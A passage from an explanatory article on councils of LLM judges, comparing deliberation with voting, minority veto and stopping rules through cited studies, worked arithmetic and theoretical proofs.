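Both answers come from the same model, so without labels there is on average no reason to prefer either, and $\Delta$ should be close to zero. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B had a $\Delta$ of 0.608 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so it switched to the peer's answer far more often than it kept its own. When the researchers removed the labels, $\Delta$ fell to 0.024. Most of the models tested favored the peer's answer, though Mistral-7B favored its own on school mathematics problems.

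These figures show that labels can change verdicts even when the arguments stay the same. They don't show that unlabelled agents choose better, since an agent that ignores authorship can still pick the wrong answer. Hiding authorship also has drawbacks, because a judge that can't recognise its own reasons can't defend them when challenged. It can also remove useful evidence in a diverse council, where one judge may be known to be more accurate on the task.

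### Answering at the same time or in turn

Judges can answer simultaneously, without seeing each other's verdicts from the current round, or in turn, with each one reading everything that earlier speakers have written. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the two formats on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts chosen were those on which the forum's commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to assign the blame to the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

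In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and an explanation. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again. They stopped when they agreed or when each had given four verdicts. The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas in which each model revised its first verdict.

| Pair | Revisions by the first model | Revisions by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 28.2% | 3.1% |
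| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini and GPT | 41.2% | 0.6% |

GPT and Gemini began with different verdicts on 46% of the dilemmas. Gemini revised its verdict in about nine out of ten of those cases, and GPT did so in about one out of eighty.

When the models spoke in turn, GPT behaved quite differently. It agreed straight away with Claude on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude spoke first, but Claude agreed straight away on only about 40% when GPT did. The two had agreed on 66% when neither could see the other's verdict, so GPT apparently moved toward Claude's verdicts while Claude moved away from GPT's. Gemini, speaking second, agreed with either partner about 90% of the time.

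Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated the two tendencies with a statistical model of all the verdicts. If GPT had given a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving the same one again were 8.3 times as high. Each earlier speaker in the current round who gave a verdict multiplied GPT's odds of giving the same one by 8.7. GPT was therefore likely to follow earlier speakers until it had given a verdict, and likely to keep that verdict afterwards. The multiplier for earlier speakers was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude, so they had almost no effect on Claude's verdicts.

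This is the strongest evidence here for recording first verdicts in private. The same model can seem the most or the least willing on a council to change its verdict, depending on whether it first answers before or after reading the others' responses. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the revision rates don't show whether the changes were improvements. The researchers ran each experiment once, and newer models have since replaced all three.

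Simultaneous answers also have a drawback, since two judges can persuade each other and swap sides. When the researchers changed the prompt to give consensus more weight, GPT revised its verdicts five times as often as before with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. Agreement rose much less, from 90.6% to 93.8% with Claude and from 82.6% to 92.7% with Gemini, and in some cases the two models had traded positions.

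A council can combine the formats by taking the first verdicts simultaneously and then letting the judges speak in turn, as in *Reasoning Jury*. A moderator model there chooses who speaks next, gives priority to jurors with an unresolved disagreement, and calls on anyone who has been silent for two turns.

### Free discussion or prescribed moves

In a free discussion, a judge can reply to an objection without accepting or answering it, so some designs prescribe what a judge must do. In *SLMJury* (2026), each judge sees its own previous judgment alongside those of its peers and must reflect, criticise and refine. In *Reasoning Jury*, the moderator asks the chosen juror to clarify a particular point and then defend or concede it. The main moves appear in the leap-year example, where B challenges C's rule with the year 2000, A supplies evidence that the rule still holds, and B concedes.

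*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) took this idea furthest, with 14 "typed epistemic acts". Every contribution carries a label such as propose, challenge, ground (tie a point to evidence), update (revise one's own position) or synthesize. A challenge calls for the other side to defend, refine, update or concede, and the software rejects badly formed moves and prompts the model again. Of four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one framed the problem, one explored options, one raised challenges and one integrated the results. Each type of move is meant to prevent a particular failure. Without challenges, weak proposals pass unexamined, and without updates, no one can tell whether an objection changed anyone's mind.

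Prakash's groups produced answers rather than grading them, so the results apply only indirectly to judges. The groups worked on 45 tasks, including software design and policy analysis, and a separate model scored the results from 1 to 10. The full procedure averaged 8.24, while free discussion among four copies averaged 7.75. Plain voting, in which four copies answered alone and an LLM judge picked the best answer, scored higher than both, at 8.78. One copy working alone scored 8.84.

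Prescribed structure beat free discussion by 0.95 points on the 40 tasks that were not routine. The labels may not be the reason, because removing them did not lower the average score (the version without them averaged 8.32), and neither did removing the roles or the staged procedure. However, Prakash ran these reduced versions on only 25 tasks and compared them with the full system's average over all 45, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. A designer who wants prescribed moves has better grounds for a simple instruction to answer each objection than for a vocabulary of 14 acts.

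### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. It makes the amount of computation predictable, but it keeps judges talking after they have settled and can cut them off before they have answered an objection. *SLMJury* uses a common alternative, in which three judges stop as soon as they agree or after five rounds. If they still disagree then, the majority's verdict counts.

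Such a council aims for consensus but does not require it. If it did, B would have to stay in the discussion until it gave up its pass, even if no one had answered its point about the year 2000. Letting judges differ follows Delphi, which normally ends with a spread of opinions. Judges are still asked to try for consensus because they have to deal with an objection before they can agree or refuse. Even elaborate procedures may not produce agreement. About half of Prakash's sessions ran out of rounds without converging and needed a fallback rule to choose the answer.

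*Reasoning Jury* uses both the arguments and the verdicts to determine when to stop. The discussion ends when all jurors agree, when a full round brings no new substantive argument, when the jurors start repeating themselves, or when they reach a cap on the total number of turns. In the example, the discussion would end once B had withdrawn its objection and no other judge had raised a new one.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical rule to decide when to end discussion of a whole batch of items. Seven copies of one model judge every item in a dataset, and after each round the researchers count how many copies are right on each item. On one dataset, the counts had clustered at zero (all wrong) and seven (all right) by round 2.

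To describe such counts, the rule lets the probability that a judge is right, written $\psi$, vary from item to item. A Beta distribution describes how $\psi$ is spread across the items, and the number of correct judges on any one item then follows a binomial distribution. Together they make a Beta-Binomial distribution, abbreviated BB. The researchers mix two of these, which leaves room for one group of items that the judges mostly get right and another that they mostly get wrong:

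$$S^t \sim w^t\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_1^t,\beta_1^t) + (1-w^t)\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_2^t,\beta_2^t)$$

Here $S^t$ is the number of correct judges on an item after round $t$, $k$ is the number of judges, and $w^t$ is the weight of the first distribution. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values set the shape of each distribution. Expectation–maximisation, a standard fitting procedure, re-estimates $w^t$ and the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values after every round.

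The rule then compares each round's fitted distribution of $\psi$ with the previous one. If $F^t(\psi)$ is the share of the distribution at or below a given value of $\psi$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two rounds is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D_t = \sup_{\psi}\,\bigl|F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi)\bigr|$$

Suppose the fit puts 40% of the distribution below $\psi = 0.5$ after one round and 43% after the next. The gap at that point is 0.03, and $D_t$ is the largest such gap at any value of $\psi$. The discussion stops when $D_t$ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. A single low value isn't enough, because $D_t$ can rise again. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the JudgeAnything dataset, $D_t$ fell below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and settled only from round 6.

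Hu and colleagues tested the rule on 22 combinations of model and dataset, each with a limit of ten rounds. It stopped the discussion after two to eight rounds, about five on average. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.03 percentage points compared with running all ten rounds, and by 0.3 points on average.

The rule counts correct judges, so it needs labelled items. A developer can't apply it directly to new, unlabelled outputs, but could run it on a labelled sample and use the resulting number of rounds for similar items. The rule also detects only that accuracy has stopped changing, so seven judges who are all wrong and stay wrong would count as stable.

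### From the revised verdicts to a result

A vote or a median is the simplest way to finish. Every judge counts equally, anyone can recompute the result, and no single model decides the outcome. In the example, a vote after round 1 gives the right verdict, although B still disagrees.

A confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to judges that are surer of their verdicts. If A and B had each given their first pass verdicts a confidence of 4 out of 10, and C had given its fail a 9, the weights would have favored the fail by 9 to 8 before any discussion. Prakash multiplies each score by the delegate's confidence, the strength of its evidence and how well its role fits the criterion. Confidence weighting works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Dalkey found no significant correlation between people's self-rated competence and their individual performance, although the more confident subgroups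 were slightly but consistently more accurate. A developer with labelled items should check each judge's confidence against its accuracy before using the weights.

A chair can weigh the arguments and write one explanation in place of three. In New York, Claude was the chair. It read all the first and revised scores, set the final grade and wrote a feedback report. On average, its total was within half a point of the mean of the revised scores, on a 20-point scale. Averaging the revised scores would have produced nearly the same grades, so the chair's main contribution was the report.

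The choice of chair can matter more than that. When *Reasoning Jury* changed the chair of two juries of open-weight models and kept the jurors, the score for finding faulty steps moved by 2.6 to 3.7 points out of 100. Discussion seems to leave less for the chair to decide, because the score moved by 6.1 to 6.4 points in a version without discussion, where one model merged the jurors' first verdicts.

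Designers also disagree about what a chair should see. The moderator in *Reasoning Jury* reads the discussion but never the problem or the solution. This restriction is meant to make it harder for the moderator to become an extra juror who steers the others, but no experiment in the paper isolates its effect. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges work without discussion, and an adjudicator then sees the original material along with their labels, reasons and notes of uncertainty. The adjudicator may add a label that all three missed.

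A council can record who still disagreed, whichever rule produces the final verdict. *Reasoning Jury* stores dissenting views next to the consensus, and 98% of Prakash's sessions ended with a minority report. Ipeirotis and Rizakos use the remaining differences to decide which exams a person should check. Claude and GPT-5 usually ended up very close, so an exam goes to a person if their totals differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini's total differs from their midpoint by more than two points. The rule flagged one of 37 exams in spring 2026.

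## What a council can catch that a vote cannot

In the leap-year example, one judge's objection lost the first vote but convinced the other two judges once they had checked it. The case for deliberation generalises from examples like this one, and it has four premises:

1. One judge notices something that the others missed.
2. That judge can put it into words.
3. The other judges can check it once someone points it out.
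4. Sound reasons persuade more often than unsound ones.

A majority vote catches a flaw only if most of the judges notice it for themselves. A council can catch a flaw that just one judge notices, but only if all four premises hold.

### Five judges and one flaw

Suppose five judges each have an independent 30% chance of spotting the flaw in an output. A majority spots it only 16% of the time, so a majority vote usually passes the output. But at least one judge spots it 83% of the time ($1-0.7^5$). So at least one judge spots the flaw but is outvoted on about two-thirds of flawed outputs.

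A developer could act on those objections by failing every output that draws one. This is a minority veto with a threshold of one judge, and it catches 83% of flaws. But if each judge has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound output, the veto also fails 41% of sound outputs.

A council could sort the objections. If a true objection prevails in discussion 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the council catches about 67% of flaws (0.83 × 0.8) and wrongly fails about 4% of sound outputs (0.41 × 0.1). For $k$ judges who each spot a flaw with probability $p$ and object falsely with probability $q$, the two rates are

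$$\text{caught} = \bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)\,s \qquad \text{false alarms} = \bigl(1-(1-q)^k\bigr)\,u$$

where $s$ is the chance that a true objection prevails and $u$ is the chance that a false one does. The one-judge veto sets both to 1.

| Rule for five judges | Flaws caught | Sound outputs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16% | 1% |
| Veto by two judges | 47% | 8% |
| Veto by one judge | 83% | 41% |
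| Council, $s$ = 80%, $u$ = 10% | 67% | 4% |
| Council, $s$ = 80%, $u$ = 40% | 67% | 16% |
| Council, $s$ = 50%, $u$ = 50% | 42% | 20% |

The 80% and 10% are invented, and the council's advantage depends on the gap between them. When both rates are 50%, discussion works no better than tossing a coin for each objection. The two-judge veto then catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms, without any discussion. The formula is also a simplification, because it gives an objection the same chance whether one judge raises it or four do.

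Shared blind spots also shrink the council's advantage over a vote. Suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to all five judges, and each judge spots the other half 60% of the time. Each judge still catches 30% overall, but only 49% of flaws are now spotted by at least one judge, and the council catches 40%. A majority vote catches 34%, twice as many as before, because the judges now tend to see the same flaws. The correlation between two judges' misses is 0.43, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If all five judges always noticed the same flaws, discussion would add nothing.

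### Minority veto, the strongest rival

Minority veto also uses objections that only a few judges raise, and it avoids the risk that a persuasive judge talks the others out of a sound objection. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, as a remedy for judges that approve too much. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models and found roughly 7.5% of it invalid, usually because it suggested a wrong fix or mentioned code that wasn't in the program.

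Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid items. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness, because a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried failing any item that at least four judges objected to. This veto caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The threshold of four came from the labelled data, so a developer with no labels would have to guess it.

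Out of 1,000 such pieces of feedback, 75 would be invalid. The four-judge veto would catch 23 of these and wrongly fail about 42 valid ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. That was tolerable in a study meant to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The veto's largest error in that estimate was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers had repaired missing labels. The estimate is close partly because the 52 invalid pieces that pass are largely offset by the 42 or so valid ones that fail. The veto is much less useful to a developer who wants to know which outputs are bad.

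The study's most accurate method also doesn't identify which items are bad. It uses labelled items to estimate how often each judge passes valid and invalid feedback, then combines those rates with the share of a new model's feedback that the judges pass to estimate how much of it is valid. If a judge passes 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and it passes 94% of a new model's feedback, then about 90% of that feedback is valid. With labels for five models, this method cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

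In the same data, a veto by any one of the 14 judges would have caught more than 70% of the invalid feedback. But the judges unanimously passed only about 58% of the valid feedback, so the veto could have failed up to 42% of it. (The true figure is lower because some judges returned no usable label, which isn't an objection.) These figures are not far from the 83% and 41% in the invented example. The judges had many correct objections and many false ones, so a process that could tell them apart would have been very useful. Jain and colleagues did not test whether discussion could do this.

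### Hidden profiles

A lone objection helps only if the judge who has it raises it. Since 1985, psychologists have studied what groups do with facts that only one member knows, and the results are discouraging.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students read the same good points. Together the four students still had all eight good points, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

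In this arrangement, called a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has favor the wrong option, and the right one emerges only if the members pool what each of them knows alone. Stasser and Titus had told the students that others might have different information, but discussion still did not correct their judgment. In one version, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with split information did choose A, but only if at least two members had supported it beforehand.

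In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to send evacuees. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-stocked hotels. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out the bridge.

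Across 15 models, groups gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. To find out why, the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could combine the facts well but hadn't been sharing them.

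In a test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling agents to share all information brought accuracy to only 46.7%. A short fixed procedure did better. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds of this, each agent summarised the evidence and voted. Three models scored between 73% and 80% this way. Making one agent in a group of four adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

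Another approach is to steer the discussion, as Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did in *Consilience* with a controller that detects repetition and early agreement. When the discussion becomes repetitive, the controller prompts the agent that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. When the agents' views diverge, it prompts the one furthest from the group to explain its view. Groups of agents made better decisions with this controller than in free discussion or with fixed turns.

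A flaw that only one judge on a council has noticed is in much the same position as the fact about the dam, even though all the judges read the same output. Councils that collect written reasons before any exchange come close to the forced disclosure that worked so well on HiddenBench, but they can still lose anything a judge noticed and left out. A judge might find a citation slightly odd, decide the problem is minor, pass the output and write only about the answer's clear structure. It therefore seems wise to ask every judge, including those that pass the output, for its doubts as well as its verdict.

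There is also some evidence that the wording of an objection carries useful information. In *Reasoning Jury*, a model solved competition mathematics problems and then retried 877 solutions in which the jury had found a defect. Its new attempts were right 71.2% of the time when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% of the time when it was also told what had gone wrong and how serious it was. The benefit is modest, and the experiment tested a model fixing its own work, not a judge reconsidering a verdict.

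### Whether judges check what others point out

Finding a flaw can be much harder than confirming it. A judge might need to test dozens of inputs to discover that a program fails, but only one to confirm a failure that someone else has found. This asymmetry is probably the best reason to expect deliberation to work, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether judges use it.

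In their experiment, one model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy of that model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer and giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also worked without the critic, reading only the answer and its defence. This setup isolates the effect of reading an objection that the judge hadn't thought of, though it isn't a council, because only one model returns a verdict.

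The critic helped on three of the five pairs of models. The judge's score rose by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. With a simpler prompt, one of these gains was only 7 points. The share of bad answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected good answers about as often as before. The critic made no clear difference on the other two pairs.

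In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it wrote. In a review of correct verdicts from full debates, these judges had done their own verification at least 91% of the time. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, apparently because it summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it.

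Two programming problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) show the difference. The first asks for a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, when every other node hangs directly from the root, but the proposed program checked only whether $s$ was less than $n$. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic then supplied the correct minimum and a failing case. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the program with $n=3$ and $s=3$, where no sum below 5 is possible, and rejected it.

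In the other problem, a critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for $n=0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such line. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, even though a quick look at the code would have confirmed it.

Judges can disregard evidence even when they found it themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. The instructions let them choose neither side. When a judge wrongly chose a side, it had usually just listed evidence for the other one, although two open-weight judges had done so in only 47% and 35% of cases. Showing a judge an objection therefore doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict.

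Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that councils of equally accurate judges may gain little from deliberating. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and members of a homogeneous council are equally accurate by construction. But two judges who each catch 30% of flaws may catch different ones, so each could point out flaws the other missed. The experiment can't show whether equal accuracy explains the lack of benefit, because the judges in those pairs also largely stopped checking, and five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

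A different finding counts against long discussions. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals and showed the judge only the critic's opening statement, the verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases on the three pairs that benefited. If that carries over to councils, nearly all the benefit comes from reading a good objection once.

### How much better sound reasons must do

A council improves on a vote only if true objections prevail more often than false ones, and the margin usually has to be wide, because lone dissenters are more often wrong than right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) had three different models discuss questions from six benchmarks. When the models split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time.

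Take 100 such splits, with the minority right in 25 and the majority right in the other 75. If the minority prevails in a share $s$ of the cases where it is right and a share $u$ of those where it is wrong, the group gains $25s$ right answers and loses $75u$. It comes out ahead only if $s$ is more than three times $u$. At 80% and 10%, it gains 20 and loses 7.5. At 60% and 25%, sound reasons still win more than twice as often as unsound ones, but the group loses almost 19 right answers to gain 15. (In practice both sides are sometimes wrong, which makes the requirement a little less strict.)

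Language models don't reliably meet this standard. In experiments by He, an LLM judge asked to decide which majorities to overturn did more harm than good. A small conventional classifier trained on features of the discussion logs did better. It improved results on all six benchmarks, and 81.2% of the verdicts it overturned were wrong. The logs evidently contained clues about who was right that the LLM judge didn't use.

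An objection's specificity is a poor guide to its truth. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges voted on whether programs were correct. Correct code was voted incorrect 33.7% of the time on close votes and 7.5% of the time on other votes. An LLM then classified 100 of the judges' wrong verdicts. Those that rejected correct code were as likely to cite a specific, checkable claim as those that accepted incorrect code. A specific objection is therefore worth checking before it is believed. Minority veto would let such objections fail correct code without anyone checking them.

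*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence from logic puzzles. Teams of agents had to work out which characters always told the truth, which always lied and which could do either. They discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its answer after hearing the arguments. Valid reasoning was the strongest predictor of improvement, and effective teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus. But pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct their own mistakes. Sound reasons should have the greatest advantage in puzzles like these, which have provable solutions.

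### Five kinds of flaw

Councils are best suited to catching a wrong step deep in a proof. Long proofs give judges many places to overlook an error. On 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 82% of the steps it flagged but found only 62.5% of the faulty ones, so a second reader could catch many more. In one solution, a juror in *Reasoning Jury* objected to the claim that every root of a polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. The juror pointed out that for $k=2$ the polynomial is $r^2+r-2$, which also has the root $-2$. Any other judge can confirm this by substitution, since $4-2-2=0$. A false objection to the same step would fail this check, so $s$ stays high and $u$ stays low.

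Whether a council catches an invented citation in a fluent answer depends on the judges' tools. One judge may suspect that a paper doesn't exist and say so. If the others can search a library catalogue, they can check in seconds, which gives the council a large advantage over a vote by judges who never thought to look. Without a search tool, they have only their memories, so they can't tell a true warning about an invented paper from a false warning about a real but obscure one, and the verdict is likely to go to whichever judge sounds surer. In that case, a veto that sends suspect citations to a person or a search engine would be safer than discussion.

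Discussion can also correct a misread rubric clause if at least one judge reads it correctly. If a rubric requires two sources "except for definitions" and two judges overlook the exception, the third can quote it to correct them. But judges that read the same text often misread it in the same way. On one set of dialogues, every confident error by the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was a "no" that all five of their judges had given. Most of these errors were about whether the conversation had depth. They suggest that the wording of a criterion can lead all the judges to an answer that the human raters didn't share. A council would have had nothing to discuss in these cases, because no judge dissented. Rewriting the clause would help more than adding judges or rounds.

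A council can do little about a flaw that no judge sees. In the Singapore study, more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently caught 20% of it, only about 4% would have got past them all. Discussion could still prompt a judge to look again and find something new, and *Reasoning Jury* allows jurors to raise new defects as they talk. But many councils skip discussion when the first verdicts agree. Tests, search tools and human reviewers are better remedies because they don't share the judges' blind spots.

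Matters of taste call for a vote. If three judges prefer a spare poem and two prefer a lush one, the two can explain why, but the other three have nothing to check. Stasser and Titus deliberately chose a question of this kind, with no agreed way to prove an answer, and their groups nearly always picked the candidate who had the most supporters at the start. If the judges on a council talk until all five agree, they have found no error, and their verdict no longer shows that readers disagree about the poems.

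## Does theory favor deliberation or voting?

Discussion improves a council's verdicts if it corrects more mistakes than it creates. In 2025, two groups of researchers published proofs about this that seem to contradict each other. One group concluded that deliberation beats a vote, and the other that it adds nothing on average. An identity that holds for every council makes both results easier to judge.

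### What discussion must achieve to break even

Let $p$ be the share of first verdicts that are right, $c$ the correction rate and $\ell$ the loss rate. If $p'$ is the share that are right after discussion, then

$$p' - p = (1-p)\,c - p\,\ell$$

The first term is the share of all verdicts that discussion changes from wrong to right, and the second is the share it changes from right to wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 first verdicts are right. With a correction rate of 40% and a loss rate of 10%, discussion corrects 12 of the 30 wrong verdicts and reverses 7 of the 70 right ones, so accuracy rises to 75%. If the loss rate is 20% instead, discussion reverses 14 right verdicts and accuracy falls to 68%.

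Accuracy rises only if the correction rate $c$ is greater than the loss rate $\ell$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.7$, $c$ must be more than 2.33 times $\ell$.

| First verdicts that are right | Correction rate must exceed the loss rate by a factor of | Highest loss rate that perfect correction could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |

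Deliberation therefore becomes harder to justify as judges improve, because there are fewer wrong verdicts to repair and more right ones to lose. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in single models that revise their own answers. But better judges might also have a lower loss rate, so a developer has to remeasure both rates after changing the judges.

The rates also depend on whose reasoning a model reads. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), two models solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 419 right alone. After reading Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 of its 81 mistakes but lost 114 right answers, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Even repairing all 81 would not have made up for the losses. Mistral got only 173 right alone. After reading Llama's solutions,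 it repaired 263 of its 327 mistakes and lost 10 right answers, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, only 1.4 points higher than Llama's accuracy alone.

Total scores from before and after a discussion don't reveal how often it corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. Reitich reexamined a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. Those totals fit anything from correcting none of its nine mistakes and losing 8 right answers to correcting all nine and losing 17.

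### Why the majority can move differently from the average

The identity describes the average accuracy of individual verdicts, but a council usually reports its majority. The two can move differently.

If three judges with independent errors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose they discuss every item until they agree, and end up unanimously right on 70% of items and unanimously wrong on 30%. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy has fallen from 78.4% to 70% because the judges now make the same errors and can't outvote a judge who is wrong.

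The majority's accuracy can also rise while the judges' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose all three judges are right on one item and only one is right on another. Four of the six verdicts are right, and the majority is right on one item. If one judge then switches to the wrong verdict on the first item and another switches to the right verdict on the second, four of the six verdicts are still right, but the majority is now right on both items.

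The identity also applies to the combined verdict, with $p$ as the accuracy of the first vote. For the three judges above, this raises the required ratio from 2.33 to 3.6.

### A proof that deliberation beats the first vote

Hu and colleagues, who devised the stopping rule based on Beta-Binomial distributions, also give a proof in favor of deliberation. They assume that each judge reads the task through some interpretation, written $\theta$. In the leap-year example, the true interpretation $\theta^*$ is the full rule for century years, and a false one $\theta'$ is the shortcut that every fourth year is a leap year. After reading the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to a task $x$, a judge updates its belief in each interpretation by Bayes' rule:

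$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

A response moves belief toward the full rule if a judge who holds that rule is more likely to write that response than a judge who uses the shortcut. Judge C's remark that 1900 is not divisible by 400 is an example.

The proof requires every judge to give each interpretation some initial belief, however small. Its other main assumptions are stronger.

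| Assumption | In symbols | Where it fails for real judges |
|---|---|---|
| The true interpretation best predicts the right verdict | $P(\text{right}\mid\theta^*) > P(\text{right}\mid\theta')$ | Matters of taste, which have no single right verdict |
| The task favors the true interpretation for every judge | $P(x\mid\theta^*) > P(x\mid\theta')$ | Items whose wording misleads the judges |
| Responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed | $P(z_1,\dots,z_n\mid\theta)=\prod_j P(z_j\mid\theta)$ | Judges that share errors, or that have already read one another |
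| At least one first response reflects the true interpretation | $P(z_i\mid\theta^*) > P(z_i\mid\theta')$ for some $i$ | Flaws that no judge sees |

The result depends mostly on the second and fourth assumptions. The fourth gives the discussion a correct answer to spread. It is often reasonable, but on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items none of the nine judges had the right label. The second tilts every judge toward the truth, so a judge that starts with equal belief in both interpretations leans toward the right one before any other judge has spoken. A plain vote would then do well too.

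Even when all the assumptions hold, one good response may not be enough to persuade a judge. Suppose that after reading the task, a judge considers the full rule and the shortcut almost equally likely. C's objection is three times as likely under the full rule, so alone it would raise the judge's belief in that rule to 75%. But if A and B each offer a reason that is twice as likely under the shortcut, the odds of the full rule become $3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, or 3 to 4, and belief in it drops to 43%. Without C's objection, that belief would have dropped to 20%.

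The first theorem of Hu and colleagues covers only this last comparison, between a discussion that contains a good response and one that doesn't. In the proof, they infer from it that average accuracy rises in every round, which doesn't follow. The conclusion is still plausible for ideal judges, because a judge that knew exactly how likely each response was under each interpretation would move toward the truth on average over many items.

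The step from average accuracy to the majority is weaker still, because the proof treats the gap between the judges' average accuracy and the first majority's accuracy as a minor discrepancy that becomes negligible in large panels. That gap is the whole benefit of voting. By the Condorcet theorem, it grows with the panel when good judges err independently, and even on Kohli's real panel it was 4.5 points. To beat the vote, a council that ends in full agreement has to raise average accuracy by more than this gap. The proof doesn't show that it will, and in several of the paper's own tests it didn't.

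### A proof that belief stays where it was

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a simpler model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. The agent picks an answer at random, using these shares as probabilities. It then reads its peers' answers and adds one to an answer's count for each peer that gave it.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and its belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

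$$0.6\times\frac{4}{6} + 0.4\times\frac{3}{6} = \frac{3.6}{6} = 0.6$$

The same result holds for any numbers. If an agent with belief $p$ and a total count of $S$ reads $n$ such answers, its expected belief is $(pS+pn)/(S+n)$, which equals $p$. Belief can go up or down in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

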